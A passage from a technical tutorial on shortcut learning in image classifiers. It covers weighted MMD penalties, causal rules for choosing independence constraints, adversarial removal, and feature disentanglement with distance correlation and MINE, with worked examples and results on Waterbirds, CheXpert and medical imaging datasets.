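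The shortcut adds a constant to the log-odds. In the earlier example of a noisy core feature, the background shifts the log-odds by log 19 = 2.9 in either direction, while the bird's shape shifts them by only log 4 = 1.4. If the shape always predicted the label correctly, its contribution would be infinite and the constant would make no difference.

### The penalty

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. Take a set Ω of functions that each turn a representation φ into a number. Average each function over both distributions, and find the function whose two averages are furthest apart. That largest difference is the MMD:

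MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of ( E_P[ω(φ)] − E_Q[ω(φ)] )

If Ω contained only linear functions, the MMD would detect only differences in the mean. Makar and colleagues use a much richer set of smooth functions, for which the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This set also removes the need to search for the best function, because the squared MMD follows from the similarities between pairs of images:

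MMD² = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Two representations have a similarity of 1 when they are identical, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. A setting called the bandwidth, γ, determines how quickly it falls.

The full method minimises

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(representations at V = 0, representations at V = 1)

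where φ(xᵢ) is the representation of image i, h is the last layer, ℓ is the loss, uᵢ is the image's importance weight u(y, v), and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weights also enter the MMD, where each pair of images counts in proportion to the product of its two weights.

A small example shows why the MMD needs the weights. Suppose that the two bird types are equally common, as are the two backgrounds, and that the background matches the bird in 90% of images. Suppose also that the representation takes one of two widely separated values. If the network encodes only the background, every image on water has one value and every image on land the other, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the network encodes only the bird, 90% of the images on water have the waterbird value, compared with 10% of those on land. Two images from the same background then have the same value with probability 0.9²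 + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from different backgrounds with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. MMD² is 0.82 + 0.82 − 0.36 = 1.28, so a perfect bird recogniser incurs almost two thirds of the penalty of a pure background classifier. With the weights, waterbirds have half of the total weight on each background. For the bird recogniser, the average similarity is then 0.5 both within each background and between them, so its penalty drops to zero, while the background classifier's penalty is still 2.

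Makar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Without weights, the optimal risk-invariant predictor has an MMD above zero, so a strong enough penalty excludes it. Weighting allows the MMD to go to zero without excluding that predictor.

With unlimited data, the weighted loss would be enough to remove the shortcut, but on a finite dataset many networks have a similar weighted loss. Among these, the penalty favours networks whose representations don't reveal the background.

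### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A network can overfit the penalty, so that the representations of the training images look the same on both backgrounds while those of new images do not. Makar and colleagues therefore choose α and γ in two steps. They split the validation data into five parts, compute the weighted MMD on each, and discard every model whose mean MMD differs from zero in a t-test (p < 0.05). From the remaining models, they pick the one with the best predictive performance.

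Ordinary validation tends to favour models that use the shortcut, so the first step is meant to remove them before models are compared on performance. However, a t-test on five numbers can easily miss a real difference, especially when the validation set is small and its MMD estimates are noisy, so a model that passes may still encode the shortcut. The validation images also need shortcut labels.

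### What the theory proves

The first theoretical result concerns the change in risk between P° and another member of the family. The risk on any member is an average of the same four group risks in different proportions. Moving away from P° shifts weight between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, or between the two groups of landbirds. The overall risk can change only if the classifier's loss on one kind of bird differs between backgrounds, and a small MMD limits that difference. If the MMD under P° is at most τ, then for every test distribution P_t in the family

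R_t(f) < R°(f) + 2τ

where R_t and R° are the risks of the classifier f on P_t and P°. With τ = 0.05, for example, the average loss could rise by less than 0.1.

The proof requires the representation to determine the label exactly and Ω to contain certain functions built from the loss. The first requirement restricts the bound to cases like Waterbirds, where the core feature is enough to determine the label. When the core feature is noisy, a representation built from it alone cannot do this. The earlier result, that the best predictor for P° is risk-invariant, does not have this restriction.

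The second result concerns how well a model learns P° from limited data, and it covers only linear models, which multiply the image by a vector of weights w. Let Δ be the difference between the average image on land and the average image on water under P°. The part of w that points along Δ responds to the background, and the MMD limits its length to τ/‖Δ‖. This makes the class of allowed functions smaller. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and lower values mean better guarantees on new data. If A is the largest allowed length of w, and the images extend at most B⊥ along Δ and B∥ in the other directions, the upper bounds on this complexity for n images are

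- with a limit on the length of w only: A √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n
- with a limit on the MMD as well: (A B∥ + τ B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n

Suppose A = 1, B∥ = 3 and B⊥ = 4. The numerator is 5 without the MMD limit and approaches 3 as τ goes to zero. Because the bounds shrink as 1/√n, the model without the limit would need about 2.8 times as many images for an equally good bound. The gain is largest when the background takes up most of the picture and differs sharply between the two shortcut values. The smaller class still contains the optimal risk-invariant predictor if the larger one did, so the restriction does no harm in principle. However, this compares upper bounds, and the true complexities could differ by less.

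Makar and colleagues say that extensions to more complex networks are possible, but they don't derive one. The bound on the change in risk doesn't assume a linear model, but its τ is the MMD on the whole distribution P°. Training controls only an estimate of that MMD on the training images, and a large network may be able to make the estimate small by memorising those images. There is also no proof that gradient descent will find a deep network with both a low weighted loss and a low MMD.

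### Waterbirds

For their first experiment, Makar and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. The background matched the bird in 90% of training images, and they flipped 1% of the labels at random. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and measured AUROC on test sets with different correlations between bird and background. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new data splits and new combinations of birds and backgrounds.

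The full method had the highest AUROC, and its advantage was clearest on test sets whose correlation differed most from the training correlation. Weighting with ordinary weight decay was the best method without an MMD penalty. Random flips and rotations, a common way to make networks more robust, did worse. This is unsurprising because they don't remove shortcuts such as the lake behind a gull.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the weights during training hurt performance the most. Replacing the two-step validation with ordinary validation had a smaller effect, mostly on robustness. Without weights in either training or validation, the classifier performed fairly consistently across test sets but poorly on all of them, as expected from the proof about the unweighted penalty.

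They also trained on data with no correlation between bird and background. The MMD penalty improved AUROC even on test data from the training distribution, which supports the claim that it reduces the amount of data needed. This benefit depended on clear backgrounds. Many of the original photographs were ambiguous, such as small ponds that mostly reflected the surrounding trees, so the researchers had selected a few hundred clear ones and generated thousands of variants from them. When they used all the original backgrounds, the benefit disappeared on uncorrelated data but remained on correlated data.

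The comparison doesn't include Group DRO, which uses the same shortcut labels. It also leaves out worst-group accuracy, so we can't compare the results directly with those in the previous section. The weighted baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. Makar and colleagues trained every Waterbirds model for 200 passes through the data, with a weight decay of at most 0.001, but Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting works best with few passes and very strong weight decay.

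### Chest X-rays

The second experiment used CheXpert. The task was to distinguish patients with pneumonia from those with no findings, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Makar and colleagues removed many X-rays of healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They tested each classifier on data with the same correlation and on data where women and men were equally likely to have pneumonia. The table gives the mean AUROC over five repetitions, with standard errors in brackets.

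| | Training correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss and weighted MMD | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |
| Weighted loss with weight decay | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
| MMD given the label, no weights | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| MMD without weights | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
| ERM with weight decay | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |

Without the correlation, the full method scored 0.06 higher than weighting alone, about three times the standard error of the difference. It lost almost no performance when the correlation stayed the same. However, it did not make the classifier invariant, since AUROC still fell by 0.10 when the correlation disappeared.

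The gap of 0.13 between the full method and ERM is harder to interpret because the ERM baseline was probably undertrained. A classifier that relies on a shortcut should do well while the shortcut holds, but ERM scored only 0.71 on data with the training correlation, well below the weighted methods, and its results varied widely between repetitions. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) reports a similar experiment on 21,232 CheXpert studies, with 50 training passes instead of 10. In that experiment, the ordinary network had the highest AUROC of all methods at the training correlation but deteriorated quickly as the correlation changed. The comparison with weighting alone is therefore better evidence for the penalty's effect.

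### Independent outright, or independent given the label

The table includes a penalty that compares the two shortcut values separately within each label, so waterbirds on land are compared only with waterbirds on water. This encourages the representation to be independent of the shortcut given the label. The alternative is to require independence without conditioning on the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the causal direction of the data determines which requirement is appropriate.

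They start from what they call counterfactual invariance. A classifier has this property if changing the shortcut and nothing else would never change its output, so a gull must get the same score in front of a forest as in front of a lake. We normally have only one version of each picture and can't check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive what a counterfactually invariant classifier must look like in ordinary data:

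| How the data arise | Source of the correlation | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the image | Common cause or selection | Output independent of the shortcut given the label |
| The image causes the label | Common cause | Output independent of the shortcut outright |
| The image causes the label | Selection | Output independent of the shortcut given the label |

Selection means that the label and the shortcut both affect whether an image enters the dataset. The last row also requires that the shortcut and the parts of the image it affects carry no real information about the label.

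Waterbirds belongs in the first row because the kind of bird determines what the picture looks like. In the example with 90% agreement, a classifier that always recognises the bird answers "waterbird" for every waterbird and no landbird, whatever the background, so its answers are independent of the background given the label. Across all images, however, its answers are correlated with the background, because it answers "waterbird" for 90% of the images on water and 10% of those on land.

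A classifier whose output is unconditionally independent of the background must answer "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. The true rates of waterbirds are 80 percentage points apart, so its error rates on the two backgrounds add up to at least 80%, and its overall accuracy is at most 60%. One classifier reaches this limit by answering "waterbird" for half of the images on each background. It is right on every counterexample and wrong on 44% of the other images, so it still uses the background, but in reverse. On a balanced test set, it would score 78%, compared with 100% for the bird recogniser.

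Makar and D'Amour saw this reversal in their X-ray experiment, where a network trained with an unweighted outright penalty learned the opposite association between sex and pneumonia from the one in the training data. They also prove that when the label causes the image, the optimal risk-invariant predictor cannot be independent of the shortcut outright if the label and shortcut are correlated and the core feature carries any information about the label.

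Pictures can also cause their labels, for example when the label records how viewers react. Suppose we want to predict whether people will like a photograph, using data from two websites. Half of the photographs on each site are sharp. Voters on one site are generous, and that site also watermarks its pictures. The share of photographs that people like is as follows.

| | Blurred | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
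| No watermark, strict voters | 10% | 50% |
| Watermark, generous voters | 50% | 90% |

A classifier that predicts "liked" for sharp photographs is right 70% of the time on either site. Its predictions are independent of the watermark, because both sites have the same share of sharp photographs, but they are not independent of it given the label. Among liked photographs, 83% of those without a watermark are sharp, compared with 64% of those with one, because generous voters also like many blurred photographs. A classifier that uses only sharpness can make its predictions independent of the watermark given the label only by treating sharp and blurred photographs alike, which reduces its accuracy to 50%. If it also uses the watermark, it can meet this condition and still reach 70%, but its accuracy falls to 64% if the watermark moves to the other site.

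### Why a weighted outright penalty works for Waterbirds

Makar and colleagues' method requires unconditional independence even though the label causes the image. This is consistent with the table of rules because the method imposes independence on the weighted data, where the label and the shortcut are already independent. Under P°, a perfect bird recogniser satisfies both rules.

The two rules still differ for classifiers in general. Makar and D'Amour prove that independence given the label is enough for risk invariance. If the classifier's outputs for waterbirds have the same distribution on both backgrounds, its loss on waterbirds is the same on both, and the share of waterbirds on each background no longer matters. Outright independence under P° doesn't guarantee this, because errors on the two bird types can cancel. A classifier that is always right on land but mislabels 20% of each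 bird type on water predicts "waterbird" for half of the images on each background, yet its risk depends on how many images are on water. The weighted loss has to steer training away from such solutions.

The conditional penalty looks like the better choice in theory, but it was less reliable in the X-ray experiments. It needs enough images of every group in each small training batch. Makar and D'Amour used batches of 64, which with their proportions contained about two men with pneumonia on average, too few to estimate a distribution. On Waterbirds, Makar and colleagues found that the conditional penalty did much worse than their weighted one at a batch size of 16 and varied more at every size. The weighted penalty estimates one difference from the whole batch instead of two from parts of it, but it still relies on the same few counterexamples, which it gives large weights.

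Makar and D'Amour tested both penalties at six levels of correlation between sex and pneumonia. The model trained with the weighted penalty depended least on sex, while the one trained with the conditional penalty kept some of the dependence. As a check, they suggest training with the conditional penalty and comparing its value on training and validation data. If the two values differ a lot, the weighted penalty may be better. But very uneven groups can make the weights unstable, so neither penalty is always preferable.

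### Evidence that the rule has to match the data

Veitch and colleagues tested their theory on text with the language model BERT. In one experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words in product reviews, made the suffix correlate with the review's rating, and later swapped the suffixes. The label causes the text here, so the conditional penalty should work better. At best, 1.4% of predictions changed after the swap with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% with the outright penalty. The classifier trained with the outright penalty also reached low sensitivity only when its accuracy fell sharply. In another experiment, the classifier had to predict the product category, and the shortcut was the review's sentiment. The outright penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. When the classifier instead had to predict how many readers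 would find a review helpful, the text caused the label, and the outright penalty gave the best results under a changed correlation.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) provide similar evidence for images in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used small NORB, a collection of toy photographs, and made the lighting depend on the type of toy. Their data came from several environments, each with its own collection conditions and a different set of toys. Accuracy in a new environment depended on which independence rule they imposed.

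| Representation independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rule (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Outright | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label, within each environment | 85.4% |

The last rule is the one their causal graph implies. The toys differed between environments, so the core features did too, which makes rules that ignore the environment invalid. Even the wrong rules did better than ERM here, but only with a carefully chosen penalty strength. As the strength increased, accuracy fell below 40% under a wrong rule but not under the correct one.

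Kaur and colleagues also prove that no single independence rule is valid for every kind of shortcut. In general, the data alone can't show whether the label causes the shortcut, the two have a common cause, or selection links them. Someone who knows how the dataset came about has to supply that information, which is much less than a full causal graph.

On Colored MNIST, where the core feature is noisier than the shortcut and the best achievable accuracy is 75%, their method reached 70.4%, compared with 30.9% for ERM. This suggests that an independence penalty can also work in the harder case, although they chose their settings on validation data from the test distribution. On Waterbirds, they report a worst-group accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 66.0% for ERM and 70.4% for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues got over 87% from both Group DRO and plain reweighting, so these results do not show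 that a penalty is better than simple balancing on Waterbirds. Group DRO probably reached only 70.4% because the baselines used environments instead of the groups defined by label and background.

### What the method needs to know

Somebody has to suspect the shortcut before training and label it in every training image, because the penalty does not address unlabelled shortcuts. Makar and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools, such as maps of the pixels that influence a prediction, to find candidates, but someone who knows the subject must still decide which features are shortcuts.

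The basic method also requires a binary label and a binary shortcut. For a shortcut with m values, Makar and colleagues propose one MMD term for each pair of values, or m(m − 1)/2 terms in total. Ten kinds of background would require 45 terms, each estimated from fewer images. Kaur and colleagues use such sums for labels and shortcuts with more than two values, and for multiple shortcuts. Other measures of dependence could replace the MMD.

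Overlap is a stricter requirement, and both the weights and the conditional penalty need it. Without any waterbirds on land, the conditional penalty would have nothing to compare with the waterbirds on water. An unweighted outright penalty could still be computed, but it can't separate bird from background if the data contain no counterexamples at all.

The causal graph can be wrong. Makar and D'Amour give the example of diagnosing a heart condition from an electrocardiogram, with the patient's age as the shortcut. The same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult, so age affects every core feature, and a classifier that ignored age would diagnose the condition less accurately. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant classifier can discard information that would be useful in every test set. For example, if only waterbirds on water left a wake, a wake would always identify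 a waterbird, but a counterfactually invariant classifier cannot use it, because the wake would disappear if the bird were on land.

Even with the right graph, the independence rules are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because they constrain the distribution of outputs over many images, not the output for each one. For example, changing the background could raise the scores of some gulls and lower those of others in a way that leaves the distribution of scores the same. The penalty would then be zero even though the classifier still used the background.

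## Separating the shortcut from the rest of the representation

Makar and colleagues use shortcut labels to weight the images and to compare representations between two backgrounds. The same labels can train a second classifier to predict the shortcut from the representation, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. A third method confines the shortcut to one part of the representation and classifies the image from the other part.

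### An adversary with gradient reversal

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into its representation. Adversarial removal attaches two classifiers to it. One predicts the label Y, and the other, the adversary, predicts the shortcut V. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its own loss L_V, and adjusts the encoder and the label classifier to reduce

L_Y − λ L_V

where L_Y is the loss on the label and λ sets the strength of the removal. A gradient reversal layer between encoder and adversary does both in one pass. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so the step that improves the adversary pushes the encoder in the opposite direction.

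For a given encoder, the best possible adversary has a loss of H(V | Z), the uncertainty about the shortcut V that remains once the representation Z is known. The mutual information is I(Z; V) = H(V) − H(V | Z), which is zero only if Z and V are independent. Since H(V) depends only on the data, raising this loss lowers the mutual information. The method therefore pushes Z and V towards unconditional independence, which is the wrong requirement when the label causes the image and the data are confounded.

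Suppose that both bird types and both backgrounds are equally common, and that the background matches the bird in 95% of images. An adversary can then guess the background correctly 95% of the time from the output of a perfect bird recogniser. The adversary's loss is 0.20 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for blind guessing. Training minimises the classification loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, which is −0.20λ for the perfect recogniser and 0.69 − 0.69λ for a representation that contains no information. Once λ exceeds about 1.4, the empty representation has the lower value. If each bird type appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the output of a perfect recogniser wouldn't help the adversary, and the objective would no longer favour the empty representation.

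An adversary can also be too weak. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while removing the author's race, for which they used dialect as a proxy. Their data were balanced, so sentiment revealed nothing about race. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looked like complete removal. They then trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the finished representations of the same tweets, and it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all the information about race. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a logistic regression could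 still recover much of the attribute after adversarial training.

When the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the encoder may have removed the shortcut, or the shortcut may remain in a form that the current adversary can't detect. The second case probably occurs because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Training a new classifier to predict the shortcut from the finished representation is a better test of whether it has been removed.

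A network trained with reversed gradients can also edit the image itself. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) put a small network called a lens in front of the classifier. The lens learns to select a region and paint over it so that the classifier fails, with a penalty for changing more than a set share of the image. This method needs no shortcut labels, but it relies on the shortcut being small and simple. In one test, each training picture contained a dot whose colour indicated the class. Accuracy on clean pictures was 28.5% without the lens and 70.5% with it, compared with 75.1% for a network that never saw the dots. For a watermark across the whole picture, the lens raised accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%. The paper leaves backgrounds to future work.

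### Splitting the representation in two

The third option divides the representation into a task part z₁ and a shortcut part z₂. One classifier predicts the label from z₁, another predicts the shortcut from z₂, and training minimises

½ (L_Y + L_V) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. L_V now has a positive sign, because the network is meant to learn the shortcut, though only in z₂. If z₂ determines the shortcut and z₁ is independent of z₂, then z₁ is independent of the shortcut too.

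Splitting the representation into independent parts, one for the label and one for the shortcut, has the same difficulty as using an adversary when label and shortcut are correlated. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove that the two parts cannot then both contain full information about their targets. They illustrate this with a noisy linear problem in which the two targets have a correlation of 0.8.

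| | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Parts independent outright | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Parts independent given each target | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Their remedy, in the last row, requires the two parts to be independent only among images that share a label, and again among images that share a shortcut value. This allows for the dependence that comes from the correlation between label and shortcut. For deep networks, they train a discriminator to distinguish real pairs of parts from pairs shuffled among such images, and train the encoder to make the discriminator fail. In a version of CelebA where most men smiled and most women didn't, ordinary training misclassified 49% of the non-smiling men, while their method misclassified 25%. Rebalancing the data also avoids the problem, because once label and shortcut are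 uncorrelated, the theorem no longer rules out two independent and fully informative parts.

### Distance correlation and MINE

Distance correlation is one choice for D. For every pair of images in a training batch, compute the distance between their task parts and the distance between their shortcut parts. Centre each table of distances by subtracting its row and column means and adding back its overall mean. Calling the results A and B, for a batch of N images,

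dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N² )

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂) )

Distance correlation is high when images that are far apart in one part of the representation are also far apart in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and over a whole distribution it is 0 only if the parts are independent, so it also captures nonlinear dependence. In toy examples with a nonlinear relationship, *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) found that minimising distance correlation had an effect but minimising linear measures did not.

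Its weakness is that each estimate comes from a single batch. In a batch of 50 images where the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, only two or three images are counterexamples. The others give almost no indication of whether z₁ has encoded the label or the shortcut.

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, trains an extra network T that assigns a number to each pair of parts. T learns to give high values to pairs from the same image and low values to pairs shuffled across images. Whatever T is,

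I(z₁; z₂) ≥ E_same[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T]

Training alternates between adjusting T to raise the right-hand side and adjusting the encoder to lower it. Funke and colleagues point out that lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee the mutual information falls. If T is a poor estimator, the bound can be near zero while the parts are still dependent, much as a weak adversary can perform at chance while the shortcut remains. Updating T many times per encoder update reduces this risk but slows training.

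### A comparison on three datasets

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ERM, rebalancing, an adversary, distance correlation, MINE and a version of MMD under one design. They used three datasets:

- Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, and the shortcut is whether the strokes are thin or thick.
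- CheXpert. The label is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the shortcut is the patient's sex.
- OCT, a set of cross-sectional scans of the retina. The label is drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the shortcut is an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

They chose the training images so that label and shortcut were each split about evenly and agreed in 95% of cases. They then tested on the original test set (which, for OCT, has no filtered images), a balanced one, and an inverted one where 95% of images had a combination of label and shortcut that was rare in training. They tried rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups, both alone and with every other method. Each cell gives the mean AUROC (%) over five cross-validation folds for the original, balanced and inverted test sets, in that order.

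| | Morpho-MNIST | CheXpert | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Adversary | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |
| Distance correlation | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
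| MINE | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 / 96 / 97 | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| MMD | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 97 | 82 / 82 / 77 | 99 / 97 / 93 |

On the inverted CheXpert set, ERM scored 46, slightly below chance. Rebalancing alone reached 84, while MINE and rebalanced distance correlation reached 85. Standard deviations across folds were 3 to 5 points for these three methods, so the data don't show that any of them is better. Rebalancing, the simplest method, produced nearly all of the gain, and combining it with an adversary lowered the score to 72. Separating the shortcut from the rest of the representation helped more on OCT, where rebalancing alone reached 90 with a standard deviation of 9. Rebalanced distance correlation reached 98 and MINE 97, both with a standard deviation of at most 1.

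Distance correlation barely helped on CheXpert without rebalancing, scoring 49. One reason is that the penalty conflicts with accurate prediction as long as disease and sex are correlated, as the theorem of Funke and colleagues shows. Batch size may be another reason, since Müller and Berens used batches of 50 on CheXpert but 256 on OCT, where distance correlation alone gained 14 points.

MINE did well without rebalancing, even though the theorem applies to it too. If it had made the two parts fully independent on the confounded training data, z₁ would have had to use the shortcut in reverse, and AUROC would have been higher on the inverted set than on the balanced one. On CheXpert, AUROC was 3 points lower on the inverted set. The penalty probably removed only some of the dependence between the parts and left what was due to the labels themselves. MINE may also handle small batches better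 because its estimator is trained on many of them.

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, reports similar results with a larger network, ResNet50. On inverted CheXpert data, the AUROCs were 45.8 for ERM, 53.4 for distance correlation, 67.4 for an adversary, 79.8 for rebalancing and 87.7 for MINE. On held-out images with the training correlation, MINE scored 93.8 and ERM 98.5, because MINE gave up a shortcut that still worked on those images.

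The design probably makes ERM look worse than it would in ordinary use. The ERM network also had to predict the shortcut, the patient's sex, from z₂. This trained the encoder to extract sex, and nothing kept that information out of z₁. Müller and Berens also chose the stopping point by validation loss, which favours the shortcut when the validation images share the training correlation. In the 2024 study, the rebalanced networks also had rebalanced validation data. If the same was true in 2026, part of their advantage comes from a better stopping point.

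All the networks were small and trained from scratch, with three convolutional layers for the digits and a ResNet18 for the medical images. The representation had only four dimensions, two for each part, whereas a standard ResNet18 has 512. Dependence is much easier to estimate between two pairs of numbers than between two long vectors, so distance correlation and MINE could do worse on representations of ordinary size. The experiments also covered only one binary shortcut at a time, with a label on every training image.

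### Whether the shortcut is still readable

AUROC shows whether the classifier uses the shortcut, but not whether the representation still contains it. Müller and Berens therefore predicted the shortcut from z₁ with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the 30 most similar images. The table gives its accuracy on the balanced test sets, where 50% is chance, and the training time on CheXpert. The adversary's network has no separate parts, so its shortcut was predicted from the whole representation.

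| | Morpho-MNIST | CheXpert | OCT | Minutes to train (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 85% | 84% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% | 2 |
| Adversary | 59% | 69% | 76% | 19 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 55% | 61% | 65% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52% | 54% | 55% | 3 |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% | 52 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 52% | 50% | 54% | 23 |
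| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% | 5 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98% | 60% | 96% | 1 |

With ERM on CheXpert, the part of the representation meant for the disease predicted the patient's sex with 85% accuracy but the disease with only 68%. The adversary left much of the shortcut information in place on both medical datasets, as Elazar and Goldberg's results would suggest. This adversary may have been too simple, since the classifiers in this study appear to be linear, and a linear adversary misses information encoded nonlinearly.

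After rebalancing, stroke thickness could still be read from the representation in 84% of digits, but the AUROC on the inverted digits was 97, so the last layer made little use of thickness. This does no harm if the classifier stays as it is. But if someone later trains a new last layer on the same representation with confounded data, that layer could use the shortcut.

Only MINE and rebalanced distance correlation brought the figure close to chance on all three datasets, and MINE was far slower. On Morpho-MNIST, MINE took 501 minutes and 4,451 passes through the data, compared with 3 minutes and 206 passes for rebalanced distance correlation. Rebalancing cut MINE's time to 103 minutes.

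### How strong the correlation has to be

Müller and Berens also varied the training correlation, up to 98%, and measured each method's gain over ERM on the inverted sets. On Morpho-MNIST, no method gained substantially at correlations up to 85%. At 95%, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points. At 98%, MINE, rebalancing and the rebalanced versions of distance correlation and MMD gained about 25 to 30 points, while distance correlation and MMD without rebalancing gained only about 10. On OCT, the gains began at around 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%.

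On CheXpert, by contrast, several methods already helped at correlations of 70% to 85%, so there is no general level below which a shortcut is harmless. The adversary got worse at correlations above 90% unless the data were rebalanced. This fits the earlier calculation, where a stronger correlation lowers the value of λ at which an empty representation becomes optimal, from 2.6 at 85% agreement to 1.2 at 98%.

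### Why MMD did badly here

MMD was the weakest of the separation methods in this study, and it scored below ERM on the original CheXpert test set. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel-based measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula points to a more basic reason. It computes the squared MMD between the z₁ values and the z₂ values, which is zero when the two parts have the same distribution, whether or not they are independent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁ for every image, the parts would be completely dependent, but the penalty would be zero. Two independent parts would incur a penalty if one took values around 0 and the other around 5.

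The formula even favours copying slightly. Its comparison of z₁ values with z₂ values includes pairs from the same image, so on a finite batch an exact copy gets a value a little below zero, while independent parts with matching distributions average zero. The OCT results resemble copying, since the two parts held nearly the same information. With rebalanced MMD, z₁ predicted drusen with 85% accuracy and the filter with 96%, while z₂ predicted drusen with 80% and the filter with 96%. This explanation assumes that the code follows the printed formula.

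Makar and colleagues' penalty instead compares representations across shortcut values, so matching representations are independent of the shortcut. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015), which Müller and Berens cite as an example of using MMD, makes the same comparison. The poor MMD scores in Müller and Berens's table are therefore not evidence against this kind of penalty.

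MMD can also measure dependence between two parts if it compares real pairs (z₁, z₂) with pairs shuffled across images. Sejdinovic and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that distance covariance, the numerator of distance correlation, is a special case of this comparison. The distance correlation rows in the table therefore show how an MMD used this way performs, and with rebalancing those rows are among the best.

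## Learning what stays the same across environments

Invariant learning uses a record of where each image came from, such as the country or hospital, instead of shortcut labels. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, and the correlation between the shortcut and the label differs from one environment to another. Suppose 90% of grassy pictures show a cow in one country and 80% do in another, while the animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both. Comparing the two countries then shows that grass is unreliable, even if nobody had suspected it was a shortcut.

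### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this idea into a training objective, called IRM for short. They divide the network into a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it, and look for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

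min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

For the usual losses, the best classifier depends only on the average label among images with the same representation. The constraint therefore requires this average, E[Y | Φ(X)], to be the same in every environment. A representation of the grass violates it, because an image with grass has a 90% chance of showing a cow in one country and an 80% chance in the other. A representation with no information can satisfy the constraint, so the objective also has to minimise the loss.

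IRM compares what the representations imply about the label, while the independence penalties of the last two sections compare how the representations are distributed. If one country has more spotted cows than the other, the distribution differs between them even for a perfect cow recogniser, but the representation of a spotted cow still implies the label "cow" in both.

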